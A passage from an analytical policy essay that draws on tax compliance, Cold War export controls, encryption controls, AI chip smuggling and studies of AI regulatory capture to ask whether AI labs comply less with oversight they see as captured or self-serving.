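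American figures show a similar contrast. The IRS's *Tax Gap Estimates for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022) put misreporting at 1% for wages and 55% for the income of non-farm businesses run by sole owners. Employers report wages to the IRS and withhold tax from them, whereas the IRS learns little about a sole owner's income from anyone but the owner.

But fear of punishment doesn't explain all of the honesty that remains. In an earlier IRS estimate, Americans reported about 37% of their least visible income. Cullen and colleagues cite a calculation that even very cautious people would report just 14% if they cared only about the odds and size of a penalty. Some of the difference may come from conscience or trust, and some may come from people overestimating the chance of an audit, which would still be deterrence.

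### Threats and appeals by letter

Tax authorities can test deterrence and moral appeals side by side by changing the letters they send. *How to Improve Tax Compliance?* (De Neve, Imbert and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments covering Belgium's whole population of income taxpayers, at different stages of the tax process. Three tested a shorter, clearer letter. Some versions of that letter added a warning about penalties. In two of the three experiments, other versions added a moral appeal, such as a reminder that taxes pay for public services or that most Belgians pay on time.

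| Letter | Complied in time with the old letter | Simpler letter | Added by a warning | Added by a moral appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax bill | 73% | +0.5 points | +0.5 | No clear effect |
| Reminder to late payers | About 44% | +10 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| Reminder to late filers | About a third | +2.6 | +2.8 | Not tested |

Clear wording helped most in the payment reminder, where the old letter had been worst. That letter was long and technical, and it scattered the instructions taxpayers needed among details meant for officials. Warnings helped at every stage, while moral appeals had no effect or slightly reduced compliance.

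The fourth experiment came closest to testing trust. About 1.5 million people filing online saw a chart of how the government spends its money, half of them before they filed and half afterwards. Those who saw it before filing did not report more income. In a survey of some 79,000 of these taxpayers, those who saw the chart first knew more about public spending, agreed with it more and valued public services more highly. Yet they were no more satisfied with the tax system and no more likely to say that people should report their taxes honestly. The chart may have had no effect on reported income because it didn't change these last two attitudes, so the experiment doesn't rule out that they affect what people report.

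In Belgium, the benefit of a simpler letter mostly disappeared once enforcement followed. Two weeks after the reminder, late payers who had received the simpler letter were 10 percentage points more likely to have paid. After 180 days, when officials had sent registered letters and bailiffs or seized income from people who still owed money, the difference was one point. The authority pursued debts above a certain size more often, and just above that threshold the simpler letter made almost no lasting difference. The letter still saved money. Near the threshold, it cut the share of people who needed chasing from 21% to 13%, and De Neve and colleagues estimate that it was six times as cost-effective as ordinary enforcement. By analogy, an AI overseer with strong powers might eventually get the same documents from a hostile lab as from a willing one, but its staff would need more time to get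 them.

Across many countries, threats raise tax compliance more than appeals do, but appeals also help. Antinyan and Asatryan (2024), in *Nudging for Tax Compliance*, collected 73 randomised trials and drew their main estimates from 53 of them. A plain reminder raised the share of people who complied by 2.7 percentage points. Moral appeals and other messages without threats added 1.4 points to that, while warnings about audits or penalties added 3.2. In the trials that reported a baseline, only about a quarter of taxpayers who received no letter complied, largely because many trials targeted people who were already late. A reminder with a warning therefore raised compliance from about 25% to 31%.

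The figure for moral appeals is not settled. The 2020 version of *Nudging for Tax Compliance*, based on 45 trials, found them ineffective on average. Antinyan and Asatryan also found signs that researchers selectively report favourable results, so the true effects may be smaller. They suggest two reasons why threats work better. Money may matter more than morals, or a letter may change people's beliefs about audits more easily than their beliefs about the state. The second reason probably explains at least part of the difference, because a letter can tell people about a fine but cannot undo years of suspicion. An AI institute would face a similar problem if it tried to answer accusations of capture by posting a statement of its values.

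These trials also mostly involved people who hadn't yet filed or paid, not people who had lied about their income. An AI company that misses a filing deadline is like a late taxpayer, and a clearer form might help it. A company that leaves a dangerous test result out of its report is more like a taxpayer who lied, because the omission is unlikely to be accidental.

### AI rules that depend on self-reporting

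Trust has almost no effect on how much income people report when someone independent has already reported it and the tax authority can act on that information. It has some effect when only the taxpayer knows the amount, but much of the income still goes unreported. By the IRS's figures, sole owners report about $45 of every $100 they earn. Reported income rises 2.6% when an average county gains a president it politically favors, which would bring that to about $46. The 9% rise implied by a complete political reversal would bring it to $49. These amounts are rough because they combine figures from different years and slightly different kinds of income. Being audited seems to increase reported income more than trust does.

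The poll tax shows the risk of relying on detection alone. Councils knew which registered residents had not paid, and could summon them to court, seize their wages or start proceedings to imprison them. Evasion still rose at least threefold, because detection deters less when an authority cannot or will not punish everyone it catches. An AI regulator has only a few large companies to pursue, so it would not run out of court time. It could still hesitate to punish several leading labs at once if the government depended on their models.

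Compliance with some AI rules is easy to check, as wage income is for tax authorities. Anyone can see whether a company has published the safety framework that California requires, and outside researchers can check many claims about what a released model refuses to do. Perceived capture should have little effect on compliance with these rules as long as somebody enforces them, although a lab could still publish a framework that commits it to nothing.

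Other rules resemble those on reporting a sole owner's income, because usually only the lab knows whether it followed its framework, what its tests found before release, how a model behaves when only employees use it, and whether a serious incident occurred inside the company. The same is true of much of the information in its risk assessments for the European Commission. Distrust is likely to do the most harm with these rules, which cover much of what an overseer most needs to know.

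Governments can reduce this dependence by having third parties report the same facts. For example, cloud companies could report very large training runs, and evaluators working inside a lab could record test results themselves. The comparison with wages holds only if the third party does not depend on the AI company for fees or access, but auditors and private evaluators often do.

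## Export controls that allies, companies and targets did not accept

Export controls restrict what companies may sell abroad. Those who resist them are often governments, large firms or engineers, who are more like AI labs and developers than taxpayers are. Since 1950, many of those bound by American controls have suspected that the rules served American companies or spies. If people comply less with rules that look self-serving, these disputes should show it. But breaking an export control usually means making a sale, so profit could explain a breach as well as distrust could. Weak enforcement or national interest could also explain it.

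### When allies kept CoCom's rules

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) describes it as a gentlemen's agreement without a treaty. Every decision had to be unanimous, and CoCom could not punish a member that ignored one. Compliance was therefore largely voluntary, although in the early years many members depended on American aid.

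Fear of the Soviet Union helped hold the group together. *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988), by the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, describes in its notes how the Korean War made Western European governments more willing to support a broad embargo. American restraint also helped. Congress passed laws threatening to end aid to allies that sold banned goods, but the State Department opposed coercion and the United States never carried out the threat. In 1954 the United States agreed to shorten the main list of banned items from 270 to 167, and other members improved their enforcement in a tacit exchange.

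Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when it kept to a narrow list of militarily significant goods. Discipline slipped in the 1970s as members asked for more exceptions, each of which let a firm make a single sale of a banned item. The United States had the strictest rules at home but requested the most exceptions, including 419 of the 1,087 requested in 1977. CoCom rejected 31 of that year's requests, none of them American, and the United States had objected to 30 of the 31.

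Some foreign officials and business people concluded that Washington was delaying their requests for exceptions in order to help American firms. Others blamed its slow bureaucracy. An innocent explanation is plausible, because American firms led the world in computers, which accounted for most of the value of the exceptions, and several departments in Washington had to review every case. Congressional auditors examined 76 requests and found that even the American delegation often could not explain the delays.

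This looks very much like perceived capture, but open defiance was rare. A State Department official estimated that governments had cited their national interest to override CoCom only about 12 times in 30 years. French officials who accused the Americans of seeking a commercial advantage still described the committee as useful. Members can evidently suspect for years that an overseer favours someone else and still cooperate, at least when they agree with its basic purpose and can veto its decisions.

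Covert sales are harder to judge. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, secretly sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Toshiba Machine had refused such requests before but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. They add that the French government later defended the French sale partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well". Toshiba Machine's decision fits Levi's account of people who obey a rule only while they believe others must too.

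But profit and weak enforcement could also explain these sales. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, reports that Kongsberg had worked with machine-tool companies in four other countries since the early 1970s to sell the Soviets sensitive equipment. A Japanese court fined Toshiba only $15,000. According to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, when firms were unsure whether the rules covered a product, those in countries with weak enforcement were especially likely to ship it. Toshiba's change of mind is good evidence that one firm's breach can lead a rival to break the rules too, but Toshiba may have concluded from the French sale that cheating was safe, not that the rules were unfair.

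### The Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s Western European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American firms from supplying the project. On 22 June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence, even for contracts they had already signed.

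European governments told their firms to ignore the embargo. The British trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, told Parliament that it was "repugnant in international law" (the parliamentary record, Hansard, 1982). Britain then legally forbade seven firms to comply (Hansard, 1986). France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texan company, to deliver the compressors it had promised. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2019), a research centre at Columbia University, counts the dispute among the most serious transatlantic disagreements over sanctions.

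The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) argued mainly that the United States had no right to command companies that were neither American nor operating in America. Buying an American component or licensing an American patent, they said, did not make a European firm American. The Communities also pointed out that Washington had based the rules on the foreign policy section of its export law, not the section on national security. They accused it of a double standard, because American law forbade American companies to join other countries' boycotts in much the same circumstances.

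The complaint about procedure was that the rules disrupted contracts that had been unrestricted when the companies signed them, and offered no compensation to suppliers that might go out of business. An earlier American embargo on grain for the Soviet Union had let existing contracts go ahead. Reagan lifted that embargo in 1981, so American farmers were selling to the Soviet Union while he asked European engineers to stop. Margaret Thatcher, usually a close ally of Reagan, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend".

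The companies delivered openly, and Washington retaliated by cutting some of them off from American goods, so weak enforcement cannot explain why they delivered. The need for gas is only a partial explanation, because Britain was not going to buy any from the pipeline, though it had jobs at stake, as did every other government involved. These governments were still keeping most CoCom rules, which suggests that they objected to this rule and not to controls in general. However, they had agreed to CoCom's rules and those rules also cost them less, so the record does not show how much legitimacy mattered apart from profit and national interest.

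It also provides little evidence of what the companies thought, because a British firm that obeyed Washington would have broken British law. An AI company facing conflicting American and European rules might similarly obey whichever government had more power over it, regardless of which it trusted.

Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, and CoCom survived until 1994. Lind and Mastanduno warn that today's controls on China could start a "downward spiral of partner mistrust, resentment, and coercion", but the 1982 dispute did not become such a spiral, and the coercion stopped when the allies refused to give way.

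### Programmers against encryption controls

In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on which products could be exported. Many programmers saw a conflict of interest, because weak encryption abroad made the NSA's own work easier. The Clinton administration gave them more reason for suspicion in 1993, when it promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the NSA had designed to let officials obtain the keys.

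Some programmers defied the controls in public. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Federal authorities investigated him for about three years before dropping the case without charges in January 1996. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with encryption code and joked that this made them arms dealers.

Others challenged the controls in court. Daniel Bernstein, a former graduate student at Berkeley, argued that requiring a licence to publish code violated the right to free speech. A federal court agreed in 1996, as did an appeals court in 1999. Philip Karn, an engineer, initially lost his challenge to a decision that allowed the export of a cryptography textbook but not of a disk containing the same code. The appeals court had agreed to rehear Bernstein's case when the government largely abandoned the controls. From January 2000, companies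 could export most encryption products after a technical review.

In the most prominent acts of defiance, Zimmermann and Bernstein refused to obey export controls because they thought the government had no right to impose them or was using them for a purpose they rejected. This is the clearest of the cases because profit cannot explain what they did. Zimmermann gave PGP away, and Bernstein wanted to publish research. Neither expected to escape notice, since both acted under their own names, and Zimmermann risked prison. National interest was, if anything, a reason to obey.

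That is still not quite a test of perceived capture, because many programmers would have objected to licensing code even if a disinterested agency had issued the licences, much as people in Alam and Rai's experiments rejected police who punished a protester they agreed with. The free speech complaint would have remained even if a neutral adviser had replaced the NSA and so resolved the complaint about its conflict of interest.

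Most software companies, by contrast, followed the rules by selling weaker versions of their products abroad, but lobbied against the controls because they feared losing customers to foreign rivals. In late 1996 the government offered to let them export somewhat stronger encryption if they committed to developing systems that let officials recover the keys. By 2000 commercial pressure, lost court cases and the growth of foreign encryption were all reasons to relax the controls, so it is hard to tell how much open defiance contributed. Public defiance faded after the controls were relaxed, but by then far fewer restrictions remained.

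AI rules could divide people in the same way. Independent developers who release models openly might break a rule in public and invite a lawsuit, while a large lab with the same opinion of the rule might obey it and lobby to remove it.

### The scale of chip smuggling

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips for training and running AI. It tightened the rules a year later, after chip companies kept selling products that fell just under the original limits. The best known came from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. Some officials thought these products gamed the rule, while Nvidia could reasonably reply that it had obeyed the limits. Profit was a sufficient motive in either case, since China imported almost $18 billion worth of one such chip, the H20, between its introduction in 2024 and the spring of 2025.

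Smuggling is harder to measure. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a central estimate of 660,000 smuggled "H100-equivalents" (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips), about a third of China's total computing power for AI. Public allegations up to the end of 2025 cover almost 300,000. Epoch AI scaled these up by assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, then combined the result with a separate estimate of the Chinese resale market. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. By that broader count, the smuggled share would be nearer a quarter.

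The other main estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. The table gives all three estimates as Epoch AI converted them, with ranges that each analyst considered 90% likely to contain the true figure.

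| Estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk, building on CNAS | As CNAS | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The totals are separate medians, so they do not equal the sum of the two years. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled in 2025, but the number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds because the newer chips were more powerful. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese records for 2024 and 2025 show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

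American prosecutions in 2025 were fairly small. Epoch AI lists one case involving 400 older chips, another involving about 1,600 H100s, and a third in which a company's plea deal covered 1,776 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China. One of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the co-founder denies the charges. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes another case from that month involving $170 million worth of servers, and Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* covers the arrest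 of a Californian company owner over more than $300 million worth of servers.

### Permission in return for a share of the revenue

Nvidia publicly opposed the controls. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China* (2026), its co-founder Jensen Huang called them a failure in May 2025 and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

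The government had by then begun to trade the controls for Chinese concessions and a share of Nvidia's revenue. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. By August it had reversed the decision, reportedly in return for China relaxing its own controls on critical minerals. Nvidia had also agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200 if the government received 25%. The chips were to pass through the United States first so that the government could collect its share as a tariff.

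Members of Congress from both parties objected. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said that the first deal signalled to China and America's allies that American security principles were negotiable for the right fee. Critics added that the constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the export control law forbids charging for licences. They also asked how a payment could make a dangerous sale safe.

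The administration replied that the H20 was an outdated chip and that selling it kept Chinese developers dependent on American technology instead of Huawei's. Trump defended the H200 sales, saying that only approved customers could buy the chips, that Nvidia's newest models were still off limits, and that the arrangement would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. If these chips posed little risk, charging for permission to export them might be bad law without being a sale of national security. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed staff to approve the sales faster. Such pressure makes it harder to believe that security alone decided each case.

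BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports, based on transcripts that House committees released on 4 December 2026, that the administration proposed a 50% revenue share, Huang suggested 15%, and he eventually accepted 25%. Huang called the demand unusual but said that Nvidia would comply if the government adopted the rule through proper procedures and applied it to the whole industry. Procedural justice research would predict those two conditions, but Huang was speaking for a company that wanted to make the sales and had accepted the terms.

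Few of the chips reached China. The Commerce Department licensed nearly 580,000 H200s, but Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The Chinese government was also limiting purchases. In August it approved imports one case at a time (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Technopolis News reports that on 17 November Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China.

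Washington had just tightened its export controls again, extending them to data centres in other countries that give Chinese customers remote access to computing power. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the Commerce Department will also require licences for advanced chips going to five countries, with an exception for businesses based in the United States. That exception may have a sound security reason, but it also gives foreign competitors grounds to suspect favouritism.

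### What drove the smuggling

The revenue deals cannot have caused most of the smuggling on record, because much of it happened before the first deal in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of Super Micro's servers reached China in April and May of that year alone, and the Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of chips entered between April and July. The timing fits a profit motive better, since smuggling grew after the United States tightened the controls in 2023 and again in April 2025, and Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the H20 restrictions ended in July.

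Chinese buyers probably never accepted the controls as legitimate. Reselling restricted chips is legal in China, and the controls exist to hold back Chinese technology. If buyers rejected the controls from the start, their opinion cannot explain why smuggling rose when it did, although it may help explain why smugglers found so many willing customers. National interest and profit were also sufficient reasons to buy.

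Weak enforcement surely made smuggling easier, but the estimates cannot show by how much. Epoch AI considered detection rates between about 10% and 80%, and based its central assumption partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Because its estimate of total smuggling depends on the assumed detection rate, it cannot be used as evidence that enforcement was weak.

Future smuggling figures will also be hard to interpret. Selling permission to export may have made the controls look less legitimate, but it also gave buyers a legal supply, which reduces the incentive to smuggle. Even if smuggling fell after 2025, it might have fallen further without the distrust. A fairer test would compare companies that faced the same prices and penalties but learned about the revenue deals at different times.

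Nvidia's conduct suggests that the effects might appear instead among bystanders, such as allied governments or employees who could report a suspicious order. Like the software companies of the 1990s, Nvidia disputed the policy, lobbied to change it and designed products around the limits. Dickson and colleagues found that players gave less help to authorities that profited from punishing people. If the same is true of authorities that profit from granting permission, bystanders are the most likely to withdraw their help, because the company that bought the permission has less reason to complain.

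In *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* (2025), a Texas National Security Review podcast, Mastanduno says that allies resent it when Washington demands restrictions from them and then makes its own deal with China, especially if they suspect that it wants to improve its trade at their expense. Allies have not yet defied Washington nearly as much as they did in the 1982 pipeline dispute, but their compliance is poor evidence that they accept the controls. A former American official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed to limit its exports only "under significant duress". Almost every advanced chip depends on some American tool or software, so Washington can punish foreign companies much more easily than it could in 1982.

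### Distillation and a rule that China does not recognise

American and Chinese officials disagree about whether any rule forbids distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

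Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing products. Those terms protect the two companies, and Chinese developers can easily see the American government's accusation as an attempt to do the same. The Chinese defence is just as self-interested. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

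If distillation helps that much, Chinese companies would have a strong reason to do it even if they thought the American terms were fair. A better test would be whether they distil the models of Chinese rivals that set similar terms just as freely. If they do, resentment of American rules explains little of why they distil American models.

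## Evidence that AI oversight is captured, or is seen to be

AI companies try to influence the rules they work under, as companies in every regulated industry do. It is harder to show that they have succeeded, and harder still to show that the public was worse off as a result. The spiral hypothesis, however, depends on what people believe about their overseers.

### Counting attempts at influence

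*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 27 "mechanisms" of capture that AI companies use. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation, and the team also read earlier work on the tobacco, oil and drug industries. The mechanisms fall into five groups. Companies can influence policy directly, for example by lobbying, and create conflicts of interest by hiring former officials. They can use their market position to set standards, and they can avoid or stretch existing laws. They can also shape what people know and say about AI, for example by funding research.

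The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. It drew 25 at random from a collection its experts had built. The other 75 were Reuters articles, sampled from search results for the months around the British, South Korean and French AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two researchers read each article separately, noted every mechanism they saw and the passage that showed it, and discussed their differences until they agreed. They counted 249 instances.

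| Share of articles containing it | Articles the experts had collected (25) | Reuters sample (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Revolving door | 24% | 5% |
| The claim that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |
| No capture mechanism | 0% | 15% |

The results depend heavily on who chose the articles, so neither sample can show how common capture is. The experts' collection consisted of articles about capture, so it contained more lobbying. The Reuters sample was more systematic, but the team had filtered it for headlines containing words such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" and "regulat-".

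The researchers also disagreed a good deal at first. They recorded exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for the remaining 35. Exact matches are hard with 27 labels to choose from, and some differences were oversights that discussion could correct. But trained readers who had helped write the definitions still often disagreed about the same article, so other teams might well arrive at a different total.

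A larger problem is that the total includes avoidance of existing law, which is not capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition. This was the most frequent group of mechanisms apart from public messaging, and it covers companies ignoring or stretching the rules on copyright, privacy and competition, for example. A company that has already steered a rule in its favour has no need to break it. The list also includes companies' public complaints of unfair treatment, which may or may not be justified.

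Birhane and colleagues say that their results cannot show whether any of the mechanisms affected regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat the capture of AI regulation as an emergency, and they leave the caveat out of the short summary on their laboratory's website. There, they define corporate capture as a process by which public bodies come to serve corporations, then report 249 cases "fitting capture patterns". A hurried reader could easily conclude that they had found 249 captured decisions.

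For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 experts on American AI policy which outcomes would amount to capture and how companies might bring them about. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 described advocacy, ten described influence over academic research, and nine described companies managing the information that officials receive. Seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status technologists, which a search of news articles would probably miss.

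These interviews record what 17 people thought was happening. Some had presumably seen it first-hand, but an expert who has read a lot about lobbying will also report a lot of it. The study is therefore at least as good evidence that people close to AI policy perceive capture as it is that capture occurs.

Companies might also gain control over regulators by supplying most of what the regulators know. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for this in the written comments that American federal agencies invite from the public before making a rule or when they want information. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 consultations related to AI. They removed near-duplicates, attachments and anything shorter than two pages, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

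Comments from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. This is evidence against the view that businesses were overwhelming officials with technical material, because their comments should then have cited the most. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, and these were more often websites than research articles, laws or government documents. Businesses were also not unusually likely to cite their own work. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 of the 779 commenters, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies.

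Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone probably do not give companies an information advantage. The qualifier "alone" is justified, because a company can tell an agency what its model does without citing anything, and officials may have no other way of finding out. Trade associations, which usually speak for businesses, cited laws and government documents much more often than the businesses did, so some of the industry's evidence may have come through them. Companies can also make their case through lobbyists, journalists and testimony to Congress, none of which the study covered.

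### Whether policy moved

All three studies measure attempts to influence policy, or what people say about those attempts. Showing capture requires finding a policy that changed.

Research on American rulemaking in general is mixed on whether public comments change rules. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, apparently so that the rule would survive a court challenge. Other studies have found that businesses disproportionately influence final rules. Tran and colleagues did not test whether any comment changed AI policy, and they chose consultations that led to an official response, which could be a report or white paper.

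In Europe, critics can at least compare drafts. Birhane and colleagues cite commentators who followed the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose AI and concluded that it became weaker at each stage, until protections for human rights were optional. They also cite documents obtained by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which says lobbying reduced the AI Act's safety obligations and won exemptions for some important products. A sequence of drafts is better evidence than a count of meetings because it shows what changed and when. But it doesn't show whether companies caused the change, or whether the stricter draft would have served the public better.

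An American executive order of June 2026 is another possible example of capture. President Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but rejected it a few hours beforehand. He reportedly did so after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former "AI czar", raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June he signed what BGR calls a scaled-back version, which set up the voluntary review of new models. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the administration had briefly considered licensing the most powerful models.

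This looks like a rule that became weaker after someone with ties to the industry intervened, but the evidence is incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported that it was not immediately clear how much the signed order differed from the one Trump had turned down. It also reported his stated worry that such a policy could dull America's technological edge, which is a public-interest argument, whether or not it is a good one. Nothing in these accounts suggests that any company asked Sacks to intervene. BGR, a lobbying firm, is also an interested source. Its commentary on the order came from a managing director who had previously been Vice President Vance's counsel, the kind of career move that Birhane and colleagues look for.

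Carpenter and Moss would probably call this a reason to investigate. Most people who hear the story will not wait for an investigation and will fill in the missing parts with what they already suspect.

### Three charges that do not fit together

Some people suspect that the AI industry weakens the rules. Birhane and colleagues point out that Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral, and that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 elections. They say that the European Commission took up the industry's call to "simplify" the AI Act before the Act was fully in force. Companies reply that some of these rules are unclear or inconsistent. The companies may sometimes be right, but Birhane and colleagues' method cannot distinguish sound complaints from self-serving ones, because it records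 both as narratives that justify capture.

Some people suspect the opposite, that the largest labs want strict rules because small rivals cannot afford to comply. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, bases its version on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists campaigned against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons, while bootleggers quietly benefited because the ban removed their legal competitors. In R Street's account, people worried about AI safety are the Baptists and the leading developers are the bootleggers. The campaigners can be sincere, and R Street says it would be unfair to accuse them of seeking capture.

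R Street argues that the leading AI labs have a strong motive to support a costly licence, because it would protect them from competition. The price of AI models of a given quality has fallen by about 80% since 2023, five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, and about ten more are close behind. Officials would also depend on the leading labs to explain the technology, and so might let them define who had to comply. However, R Street does not identify a rule that a lab has obtained in this way.

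Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also opposes a central AI regulator but doubts this argument. Ball writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, though they have often turned existing rules to their advantage. Ball is more concerned that lawyers, teachers, doctors, media companies and many other professionals, whose income AI threatens, might try to use a central regulator to slow it down. An AI lab could therefore sincerely believe that the professions its products compete with had captured its overseer.

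The first two suspicions can both be true of different companies or different rules. But someone who holds both can interpret almost anything a lab does as capture, seeing opposition to a safety law as an attempt to weaken oversight and support for it as an attempt to shut out rivals. They never have to change their mind about the lab, which is one reason to ask accusers to say in advance what the public interest requires and what evidence would clear the company.

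A third charge is that governments use AI oversight for national or party purposes. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the Trump administration put the force in charge of dealing with the leading labs. Its members include Vice President Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Bessent are political appointees who serve at the president's pleasure. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and describes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as a "bogeyman" for Trump's movement. CSIS saw signs of politicking inside the administration over which agencies would lead the work set out in the June order.

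This charge also has a reasonable answer. Elected governments are supposed to direct policy, and an intelligence chief is an obvious person to involve if the main fears are cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic signed the same commitments as its competitors in September 2026, so those commitments show no sign of worse terms for a disfavoured company. The charge would be much stronger if officials punished one lab for something they had excused in another, but they currently have few formal powers to do so.

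Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the public interest. Birhane and colleagues treat appeals to national interest and to "the AI race" as ways of excusing capture. The administration sees winning that race as the public interest. Data on lobbying would not settle this, because the two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a lighter rule diverted policy from the public interest.

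### Who trusts whom to regulate AI

Surveys show that many people doubt the government's ability to oversee AI, but they don't show which of these suspicions explains the doubt. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 62% of American adults had little or no confidence that their government would regulate AI effectively, as did 53% of AI experts, whom Pew drew from authors and speakers at AI conferences. These experts are the closest group in the polling to the developers in the spiral hypothesis. Similar shares, 59% of the public and 55% of the experts, doubted that companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

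Pew collected those answers in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Its later survey of 25 countries, *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), found that in the median country 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Americans were divided about their own country, with 44% trusting it to regulate AI effectively. That included 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats, counting people who lean towards each party.

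That gap resembles what Cullen and colleagues found in tax records, where people seemed to comply more when their own party held the presidency. If trust in AI oversight also depends on who is president, about half of the public may change its opinion after an election even if the testers, tests and companies stay the same. Establishing this link would take a second survey that asks the same question under a president of the other party.

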